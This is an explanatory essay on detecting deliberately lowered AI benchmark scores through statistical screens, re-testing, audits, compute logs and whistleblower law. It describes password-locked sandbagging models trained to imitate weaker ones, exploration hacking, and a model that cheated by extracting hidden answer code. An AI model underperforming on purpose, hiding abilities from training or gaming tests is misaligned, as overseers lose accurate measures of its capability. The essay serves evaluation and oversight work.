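If a model is much more useful than you would expect from its published scores, those scores may be too low. Epoch AI has tested how usefulness relates to scores on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It grades each result by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

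In the first results Hong and colleagues published, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65% on the hand-graded tasks, although the Bayesian ECI later gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being the more capable model. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

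A naive screen would flag Fable 5.2 because its benchmark scores look low for how well it works, even though it had just set a record on the ECI and Anthropic was therefore unlikely to be making it look weak. Hong and colleagues give several ordinary reasons for such gaps. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests. The models also did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work that requires judgment. Either of the last two reasons could make GPT-6.2 Astra look better on benchmarks than on Epoch AI's tasks, even if nothing is wrong with Fable 5.2's scores.

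The answer also depends on which kinds of work the test covers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, prepared with 14 specialized data companies. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on that test, although it was weak at software engineering. Someone who relied on Epoch AI's tasks would suspect that Fable 5.2's benchmark scores were too low, but GDPx gives less reason for that suspicion.

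Performance on real work is still a useful check when a developer has carefully lowered every benchmark score, because customers will notice that the model does everything better than its ECI value suggests. The index keeper should look for models that do much better than their ECI values suggest across many kinds of work. This check comes too late for a model that the developer does not release.

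### Scores against computing power and pretraining loss

A prediction based on information other than benchmark scores could in principle reveal an overall drop that residuals miss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six forecasting methods. Some predict a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability and then derive the score from it. An index keeper could forecast a new model's results with such a method and check whether its actual results fall short. But computing power is now a poor guide to a model's ability, and a release date doesn't indicate how good a particular model should be.

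Kaplan's article of December 2026 shows that pretraining loss is only loosely related to the finished model's ability, even though loss looks more promising because it measures the model itself. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 lists them, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
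| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's index value is 22 points higher. An index keeper who expected them to score alike would have thought GPT-4o was underperforming badly. The gap arose because OpenAI gave o3 far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index value.

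Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. An index keeper needs only that minimum to screen for underperformance, and could estimate it from how well the developer's earlier models with similar loss normally scored after further training. A new model that scored below the minimum would deserve a flag. The comparison should use models with a similar amount of reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4.5 scored 137, and it would be strange if OpenAI had given another model with the same loss as much reinforcement learning as o3 and it also scored 137.

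Even between similar models, the relationship between loss and index value is too loose to reveal a small reduction in score. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an index value of 175.8. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss, 0.237, but scored 179.4. That 3.6-point gap is larger than the 3-point reduction that would hide about 2.6 months of progress, yet nobody has suggested that Anthropic held the August model back. Opus 5.5 also scored higher than the August model, at 177.4, despite a worse loss of 0.243.

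The relationship between pretraining loss and the ECI also changes over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ECI did not speed up nearly as much. An index keeper that had fitted the relationship to older models would have expected very large gains from the new ones and flagged honest results as too low. The acceleration may be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI acknowledged having only a small amount of text for the measurement.

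A developer can also make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. 机器之心 lists methods from Kaplan's article, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. A developer that wanted to hide a strong model could raise the reported loss until it was consistent with the lowered benchmark scores. Comparing the loss with the scores is therefore of little use unless an auditor has verified the loss.

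### False alarms when testing many benchmarks

An index keeper that runs all these checks on dozens of benchmarks will find something odd about almost every model. Suppose it flags any score so low that an honest model would have only a 5% chance of doing as badly. With 40 independent benchmarks, an honest model would get two flags on average, and its chance of getting at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 87\%.$$

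The risk of a false alarm is greatest when someone picks the most suspicious score from the results and then calculates how unlikely it was. The calculation has to account for every score that could have looked suspicious.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 benchmarks, the screen flags a score only if an honest model would have at most a 0.125% chance of scoring that low or lower. This keeps an honest model's chance of getting any flags at or below 5%, but it makes the screen much less sensitive. With the standard deviation of 8.5 points from the first example, the shortfall needed for a flag rises from about 14 points to about 26, which is more than most developers would need to lower a score.

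A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, suits a screen whose flags lead only to further checks. It limits the expected share of flags that are false. For each score, the index keeper works out the probability that an honest model would do as badly, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. The index keeper compares the smallest with 0.125%, the second smallest with 0.25%, the third with 0.375% and so on, finds the last probability that is within its limit, and flags that score and every score before it. If five benchmarks each had a probability of 0.4%, the Bonferroni correction would flag none of them, but the Benjamini–Hochberg method would flag all five because the limit for the fifth is 0.625%.

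Running fewer tests is better still. An index keeper could decide in advance to examine only the average residual on the benchmarks that a rule uses, which is one test instead of 40. It could deposit that decision with a third party before the scores arrive, as it could with secret weights. The same corrections apply when screening many models, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about five of every 100 honest models.

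### What a flag justifies

Suppose that 1% of models are deliberately underperforming, and that a screen flags 60% of those and 5% of honest models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are underperforming and the screen flags 60 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The chance that a flagged model is guilty is therefore

$$\frac{60}{60+495}\approx 11\%.$$

If an index keeper published every flag as an accusation, it would accuse about eight honest developers for each guilty one. Passing the screen lowers the probability that a model deliberately underperformed but doesn't rule it out, since the 40 cases that the screen missed make up 0.4% of the unflagged models.

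The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 1%, and nobody knows the true rate. It should be higher where a developer has a lot to gain, for instance when a model scores just below a threshold that would delay its release. If 10% of such models were deliberately underperforming, the chance that a flagged one is among them would rise to 57%. The same flag means very little for a model that no rule affects.

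A second flag helps if it comes from a separate source of evidence. If two checks each had the same 60% and 5% rates and their errors were independent, a model that failed both would have a 59% chance of being guilty, even starting from the original 1%. In practice, one innocent cause can trigger several checks. Too small a token budget can lower a model's residual, leave easy questions unanswered and put the score below its predecessor's, so three flags may be only one piece of evidence.

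An index keeper can measure how often the screen raises false alarms and how often it misses underperformance. Developers of most older models had little reason to score low, so the share of those models that the screen flags is a reasonable estimate of the false alarm rate. To estimate the miss rate, the index keeper could deliberately lower some models' scores, for example by limiting their reasoning or training them to fail, and count how many the screen misses. That miss rate would apply only to the methods the index keeper tried.

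An 11% chance that a flagged model is underperforming justifies a closer look but is far from proof. The index keeper could mark the score as provisional and ask the developer for the test settings, the individual answers and an explanation. The developer's response should resolve many flags, for example by showing that a question was blocked or a token limit was set too low. If the explanation doesn't account for the gap, the next step is to test the model again. In the example, the index keeper would retest at most 555 of the 10,000 models, and those 555 would include 60 of the 100 that were underperforming.

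## Testing the model again independently

A developer that lowers all its scores consistently can pass every statistical screen, but a new test may still expose it. If an evaluator runs the model again with more effort and the model scores clearly higher than its developer reported, the reported score was too low, whatever the reason. Road tests exposed Volkswagen in a similar way, by showing that its diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in laboratory tests.

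A thorough re-test has six steps. The evaluator confirms which version of the model it has, gets access without the safeguards that block answers, chooses private tasks, and runs them with its own tools and computing budget. It then trains the model a little further to see whether its scores jump, and compares any jump with that of models known not to have been trained to underperform. The early steps can reveal that the developer tested a weaker version of the model or put too little effort into testing it. The further training is meant to catch models that their developers have trained to fail. Re-testing cannot help with a model that outsiders don't know exists.

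### Confirming the version

A developer could give the evaluator an older checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) or a smaller model under the same name. When it reports a score, the developer can deposit a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the evaluator later receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it can calculate the hash again and detect a swap. But a matching hash doesn't show that the file contains the developer's best model.

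Evaluators often test a model through an API, which connects them to the developer's own servers, so they can't inspect the model file. The developer could send their requests to a weaker model. If the model is on sale, evaluators can check for this by asking the same questions through ordinary customer accounts. Suppose the model answers 60% of 400 questions correctly through customer accounts but only 50% through the evaluator's access. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

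That comparison isn't possible with an unreleased model. The evaluator would instead have to run the model on computers it controls or watch the company's engineers load the model. Companies sometimes let outsiders test such models. METR states in its *Progress Report March - June 2026* that it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them.

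### Access without safeguards

Safeguards can make a benchmark measure what a model will answer rather than what it can do, as happened with Fable 5. The evaluator therefore needs a version without safeguards, and ideally the normal version too, because comparing their scores shows how much of a low score comes from the safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version to evaluate (METR, 2026).

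When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also let it read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal a decision to fail. METR used AI to review the reasoning, and *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. This is better evidence about model sandbagging than about developer sandbagging. A model that decides for itself to fail may have to think about how, but one that its developer has trained to fail can get the answer wrong without that reasoning.

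### Private tasks, tools and computing budget

The new tasks should cover the same abilities as the benchmark with the suspicious result, and the developer shouldn't have seen them. Since the developer can record any task sent to its API, the evaluator can hold back half of the new tasks for a later round.

An evaluator that uses its own tools doesn't have to rely on the developer, which could supply weak ones, but it may get poor results because it doesn't know the model well. METR has its own agent software, and OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Running some tasks with each setup would show which suits the model better. The evaluator should also keep raising the token budget until the score stops improving. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

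Testers should run other models on the new test under the same conditions. If the suspect model scores 12 points higher than its developer reported, and rival models score 9 points higher than their developers did, most of the gain probably comes from a more generous test. Only about 3 points would need a separate explanation.

### Why a little training can reveal a hidden ability

A model trained to fail usually keeps the underlying ability but learns not to use it under certain conditions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so a model should need only a few training examples to learn it, just as a few examples can stop a model from refusing requests. Learning organic chemistry from scratch would take far more examples.

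The evaluator can train a copy of the model on one or a few correct solutions and test it on other tasks of the same kind. A large jump in score suggests that the model already had the ability.

An independent retest should use the same questions before and after training, because this makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right before training and 60 after. With two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so a 10-point gain would be weak evidence of improvement. With one set, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which ignores the questions whose result didn't change. If 14 went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time.

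### The UK auditing game

The UK's AI Security Institute ran the most informative trial of these methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do badly on tests. The auditors had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The institute reports that the project studied ten detection methods in all.

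The red team used password-locking to make its sandbagging models, as van der Weij and colleagues had, so that the researchers could confirm the hidden ability was still there. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task with the password than without it.

The red team made both sandbagging models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to imitate its much smaller relative, Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar imitated the smaller model on almost everything. Oak did so only on hacking challenges, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent the description of its tools. The red team also trained some models to behave in strange but harmless ways to mislead the auditors.

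The auditors had the weights of all five models and, for comparison, an honest copy of the smaller Llama. They spent 160 person-hours auditing the models without training them, then 80 more with training allowed. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
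| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

These numbers probably overstate the auditors' confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model. But the verdicts were still poor. Without training, the auditors judged only Oak correctly and recommended only Cedar for release. With training, they judged Cedar and Maple correctly but got Oak wrong.

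Reading transcripts failed against Cedar because its mistakes looked like those of a real weak model. Taylor and colleagues' red team went further than van der Weij and colleagues by training Cedar to match the smaller model's probabilities for each possible next token. This makes the check for missed easy questions look less promising against a skilled developer.

Different prompts didn't separate the groups either. The auditors tried sixteen system prompts besides the usual techniques, and even irrelevant text such as Bible verses sometimes improved the honest models. Probes, which are used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, responded to Cedar. But they also responded to the double negatives, and the auditors didn't consider them reliable enough.

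Training worked much better. For each task, the auditors took one solution from a stronger model and trained the suspected model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose on the tasks where it had been sandbagging, and the size of the rise matched the amount of sandbagging fairly well. The auditors ran out of time before they could train Oak on a hacking challenge. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

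Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges after training on one graduate-level science question, but Oak gained nothing on them from training on examples of coding or general reasoning. Training on a different kind of task can therefore miss deliberate underperformance, so an evaluator who suspects that a benchmark score is deliberately low should train the model on tasks very similar to that benchmark's.

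The auditors' mistakes about honest models are a warning to anyone who plans to publish accusations. Yew was exactly as capable as the small Llama they used for comparison, but they found it suspicious, largely because they expected a bigger model to do better. In an easier practice round, where honest models had no misleading habits, the auditors accused no honest models and caught one of two sandbaggers.

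Researchers, not companies with a motive, had made these models underperform. The experiment used ten models across both rounds and one team of auditors, which is too few for a reliable detection rate. Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. Taylor and colleagues consider their design representative of a malicious developer, since such a developer would train the model directly. But their red team was not allowed to train models specifically to defeat tests of internal activity, and a real developer could.

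### Hidden ability or new learning

The main objection to training is that it may create the ability it is meant to reveal. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that a better score after training doesn't by itself show whether the model has a new ability. This is true of both imitation and reinforcement learning.

In one example from the auditing game, models had to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against a program that always played the same way. After seeing one winning game, most models scored close to 100% because they could repeat its moves. The high scores therefore do not show whether the models had been hiding any skill.

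Oak is a harder case. Its password raised its score on hacking challenges by 13 points, but training raised it by about 35. The extra 22 or so points may have been new learning or an ability that the password did not bring out. Either way, someone who took the full gain from training as the amount Oak had been hiding would have overestimated that amount nearly threefold.

An evaluator can use several controls to separate the two explanations:

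- **Very little training data.** One solved chemistry problem may teach a model the expected format or encourage it to try, but it can't contain the facts needed for a hundred unrelated problems.
- **New tasks with different answers.** The tasks used for the final score should not share a solution with the training example, as the tic-tac-toe games did.
- **Separate tasks for choosing the best version.** Taylor and colleagues' auditors kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score. This favours lucky results, so an evaluator should choose the stage on one half of the tasks and report the score on the other half.
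- **Unrelated training.** If an example from another field raises the score just as much, the gain probably isn't specific to a hidden ability in the suspicious field.
- **The same training for honest models.** This shows how much a model usually gains when it had nothing to hide.

However, when training in one field improves a model's performance in another, the model may be either honest or sandbagging. The honest small Llama gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one coding example, the same as after training on a reasoning example. Cedar, the broad sandbagger, also improved across fields.

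The comparison with honest models is the most important control. Suppose five honest models gain 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points from the training, an average of 6, and a suspect model gains 20. Allowing for the small number of comparison models, the excess of 14 points is about four standard deviations, and fewer than one honest model in 100 should gain that much. About one in 18 should gain 13 points or more. These estimates assume that honest gains roughly follow a normal distribution, which five models are too few to confirm.

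The honest models also need to start from similar scores. A model at 95% can gain at most 5 points, so comparing against it would make an ordinary gain by a model at 50% look suspicious. Older models from the same developer would be useful comparisons if they predate the rule.

Better controls would make flags much more reliable. In the earlier screening example, 60 of the 555 flagged models were underperforming. If a re-test flagged 90% of those 60 and 10% of the rest, it would flag 54 underperforming models and about 50 others. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would reduce the number of wrongly flagged models to about 10. These rates are invented, and nobody has tested enough models to replace them with real ones.

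Evaluators currently have to rely on controls to distinguish teaching a model from bringing out what it already knows, but there may eventually be a more principled measure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions of this difference, and its theory could help set a limit on how much an evaluator should let a model learn.

A regulator can often avoid having to decide whether a developer cheated. Taylor and colleagues found that removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers remove it by training the model on the same kind of task as the test. A regulator could adopt the score the model gets after this training. For the comparison to be fair, it would have to train every model this way, including those nobody suspects. Otherwise an honest developer whose model was flagged would receive a higher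 score, and a stricter limit, than an equally capable rival.

### What a re-test can rule out

A low score on a re-test is only weak evidence that the model can't do better, but a rule that limits highly capable models depends on knowing how capable they could be.

Redwood Research gives three conditions that must hold for a test after training to set an upper limit on a model's capability. Any underperformance on the final test must also occur during training, the training must penalize it, and the training must then remove it. Each of these conditions can fail.

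The first condition depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood imagines a developer that has ten dangerous tasks, trains its model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms only when asked to collude with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training does not address the underperformance. Oak likewise kept underperforming when the auditors trained it on other subjects.

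The training penalizes poor work only if someone can recognize good work. Demonstrations by people or weaker AIs may teach a strong model to do worse. AI agents don't always work like people. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Forcing them to copy a human approach could hide some of their ability.

Reinforcement learning avoids the need for demonstrations, but it can only reward what the model tries. In a tactic called exploration hacking, a model avoids the approaches that would work, so training never reinforces them. Redwood suggests having people or another model propose specific approaches and check that the model carries them out. A developer would find it more practical to make the model fail at a task so consistently that a short, cheap round of reinforcement learning has no successes to reward.

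Redwood also distinguishes limits on what the model will do by itself from limits on what people can do with it. For the second kind, the evaluator's team must be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. This is realistic when those people are a few terrorists. Under a pacing rule, the people who matter are the developer's own researchers, and a small outside team can't credibly stand in for them because they know the model better and have far more computing power.

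Practice on known cases can show how much ability a re-test misses, as it can for a statistical screen. The evaluator itself locks an ability in some models, and a separate team tries to recover it. This tests recovery only up to a level of ability that someone has already observed. A regulator can add a margin to the final score based on how much ability the practice runs missed.

### Models that are getting harder to measure

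Even an evaluator with full access needs a set of tasks that the best models can't fully solve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

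Long tasks are expensive to build and calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people do each task would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different assumptions hardly changed the doubling time but did change the horizons. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 24 hours could really be 10 or 55. At the current pace, horizons take more than four months to grow by that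 factor. Comparing two models on the same tasks is therefore a more reliable re-test than checking whether a model's horizon has passed a fixed number of hours.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its own agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's measurement depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure, but counting them as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. An evaluator could repeat the task after closing the loophole.

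Work that requires judgment is even harder to grade, and it matters a great deal to rules about AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a press account of two such tests. In one, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a developer had weakened a model on work like this, an evaluator would struggle to produce a good demonstration for training and might blame the poor result on a weakness that all current models seem to share.

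### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice already commit to much of this when they evaluate severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes both under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adapting the computing budget and tools or training the model further. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what malicious users could get out of the model and how the developers expect customers to use it.

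Evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Twenty days is about 640 person-hours for a team of four. The auditors in the UK game had 240 person-hours for five models and didn't finish, even though their tasks were short.

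Developers must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. The developers may not store or analyse the questions and answers from external tests without permission, which addresses the concern that private tasks could leak through an API. It would be hard for an outsider to check whether they comply.

One exemption in the Code could give developers a reason to lower their models' scores. A developer can skip external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A developer that deliberately lowered those scores could therefore avoid the test most likely to reveal that it had done so. The Code requires proper elicitation for these benchmarks too, and the developer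 must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, but the developer makes the comparison itself. The EU's AI Office could solve most of this problem by having an outsider re-run the benchmarks for some of the models for which developers claim the exemption.

The Code is also voluntary, though following it is one way to comply with binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. It concerns dangerous abilities, so a pacing rule based on the ECI would need its own elicitation standard for ordinary coding and mathematics tests.

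### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator of an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation for almost everything. METR disclosed that it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public summary. The API access it listed did not include the ability to train the model, so METR could not have used the method that worked best in the UK game.

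Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that evaluators are less independent than they appear. He mainly criticizes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of such evaluators. He says its check on employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it would miss someone who had just left or was waiting for a job offer. He also points out that no condition can stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh.

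The worry about access is especially serious for deliberate underperformance. A developer that wants a low score would be pleased with an evaluator that didn't try very hard, and a report that finds little dangerous ability looks like good news to everyone. The evaluator could produce such a report without falsifying anything, by stopping before the expensive training step.

An assessor's tie to a competitor might bias it the other way, since the competitor could gain if its rival faced tighter limits. Bak-Coleman notes that OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. He grants that the investment doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement.

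Part of the answer is in AEF-1, which bars the developer from exercising organizational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Disclosure has worked to some extent. Bak-Coleman's example of an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it comes from METR's own report on that assessment. METR also negotiated the right to say when redactions mattered to its findings. Readers can take these facts into account because METR disclosed them.

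But disclosure can't replace a test that the evaluator never ran. Bak-Coleman's proposed standards, such as the *PNAS* rule that authors declare interests from the past 48 months, would fairly easily close the gap in disclosure of recent employment. Evaluators' dependence on developers for future access needs a different remedy. The EU's Code forbids legal or technical retaliation against outside evaluators who test a model after its release, as long as they follow certain rules, and it normally lets a developer delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But it doesn't oblige a developer to invite the same evaluator again.

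A regulator could choose the evaluator itself and pay it from a fee charged to all developers. It could also require developers to give any evaluator it chose the same access, including permission to train the model, and treat a refusal as a failed test. The evaluator would then have no reason to please the developer. This arrangement would cost more, and few organizations have the necessary skills. Many people with those skills learned them at the companies they would be testing, so a strict ban on past ties could leave the regulator with weaker evaluators. Banning only recent ties and requiring full disclosure of older ones seems a better compromise.

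Even an evaluator chosen this way would depend on the developer for some facts. METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and the answers increased METR's confidence that the results weren't misleading. A developer that had deliberately lowered its scores could lie on such a checklist, but an investigator could then compare its specific written answers with the company's training records and with what its employees know.

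## Using company records and whistleblower reports

A re-test may expose an overall drop in a model's scores, but it can't show why the developer reported less than the model can do. The evidence for that is in the scores the company's staff recorded and in what they told one another about the test. Outsiders can get this evidence through an audit or from an employee who comes forward.

### Records that could settle the question

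| Record | What it could prove | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | The developer had seen a higher score before it reported the low one | Different settings, or one lucky run |
| Training logs, with code and data | Someone trained the model to give wrong answers or imitate a weaker model | Research on sandbagging, or training to refuse harmful requests |
| List of saved model versions | The developer submitted a weaker version than its staff were using | The newer version was unfinished at the time |
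| Instructions to evaluation staff | Someone asked for a low score, or for a weak test because of a rule | A budget limit that applied to every test |
| Logs of internal use | Researchers relied on the model for work that its score suggests it can't do | A short trial |

A sequence of records usually proves more than any single record. Suppose a model scores 178 on the ECI in an internal test on Monday, a manager asks for a smaller token budget on Wednesday, and the company reports a score of 174 the following week, just under a limit of 175. Each event alone has an ordinary explanation, but together they show that the company knew about the higher score before it changed the settings. The manager's message may also show why it changed them.

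Records can also clear a developer, for instance by showing that it used the same small budget for every test before the rule existed.

A developer that expects an investigation can avoid creating the most damaging documents. A manager can give the instruction to underperform in person, or make sure that nobody runs a thorough test, so that there is no high score to find. Logs of internal use are valuable in that case, because they can provide evidence of what the company's best model does in practice even if the company never tests it properly.

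Investigators also need companies to keep their records. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years. That duty doesn't cover raw test results or training logs. A pacing rule should require companies to keep those too, starting before anyone has reason to suspect underperformance.

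### What auditors could find

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of audit and gives its own very uncertain estimates of the costs.

| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of API access to several versions, and written statements from the company | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
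| 2 | Months of work, with samples of training and testing logs, decision records and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years of full access to models, and to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

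At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, examine the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, and check that the model they tested is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues expect these checks to expose a company that publishes only its favourable results. A developer that wants to look weak would instead leave out its high scores, so the auditors would have to search for those.

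But level 2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and an investigation of a suspicious score has to find out whether it is. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch most concealment only at level 3 and above. In January 2026 they thought level 3 audits might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

A regulator may be able to check one score without waiting for a full level 3 audit, which covers everything a company does. Auditors could ask for the same depth of access to the records and messages of the people involved, but only for the weeks around the test. They would still need a list of every model the company had at the time. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a well-behaved model and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

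### Automated review and compute logs

A large AI company runs far more experiments than people could review, so the automated auditors that AI Futures Project suggests would have to screen them first. If a company ran 50,000 jobs a month and the AI wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would have 50 false alarms to check each month.

Some of the flagged jobs would be legitimate research. A developer's safety team may train models to fail on purpose, as the researchers in the UK auditing game did. The auditor would have to check whether the developer had submitted one of these experimental models for its official score. The auditor should also choose the reviewing AI, since a developer could train its own model to overlook such jobs. Reviewing training jobs would not catch weak elicitation, which requires no training.

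In November, AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan for company records, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job that uses its AI chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the time and who started the job. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data, and identify any AI agent that launched the job. Entries for jobs running models that staff use internally would name the model.

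The company would sort the jobs into capability research and other work, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify them. Each disclosure would give an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research.

The published totals cover only how the company uses its computing power, so they could be accurate even if a benchmark score was false. The underlying log would be much more useful because it could show that an undisclosed model existed, that staff had tested it, or that researchers were using a stronger version than the one the company submitted.

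Checking a random sample of computing jobs would rarely reveal deliberate underperformance, because training a finished model to fail takes little computing power. Suppose the company labeled that job as something other than capability research, and it used 0.1% of the computing power of all jobs labeled that way. A sample of 30 of those jobs, chosen in proportion to computing power, would include it only about 3% of the time. An auditor investigating a score should instead review the records of every job that changed the model between the end of its main training and the test.

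Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the totals through a channel with penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They accept that executives could still lie but expect the legal risk to make chief executives and boards check the figures. That seems plausible, and such checks would make it harder for senior managers to avoid finding out how their staff produced a score.

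### Whistleblower protection and penalties

Auditors may not know where to look, but an employee who took part in the underperformance can point them to the relevant week and log. The table summarizes the protection that employee would have.

| Law | Who gets protection | What they may report | To whom | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with the state's general labour law | All employees for violations of law; risk staff also for catastrophic dangers | False statements about catastrophic risk, other violations, and catastrophic dangers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with power to act | Up to $1 million per violation by a large developer; up to $10,000 for retaliation, plus damages |
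| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Workers whose contracts fall under EU law; signatories make a wider promise | Breaches of the Act; under the Code, systemic risks | The EU AI Office, through an online tool, or other authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
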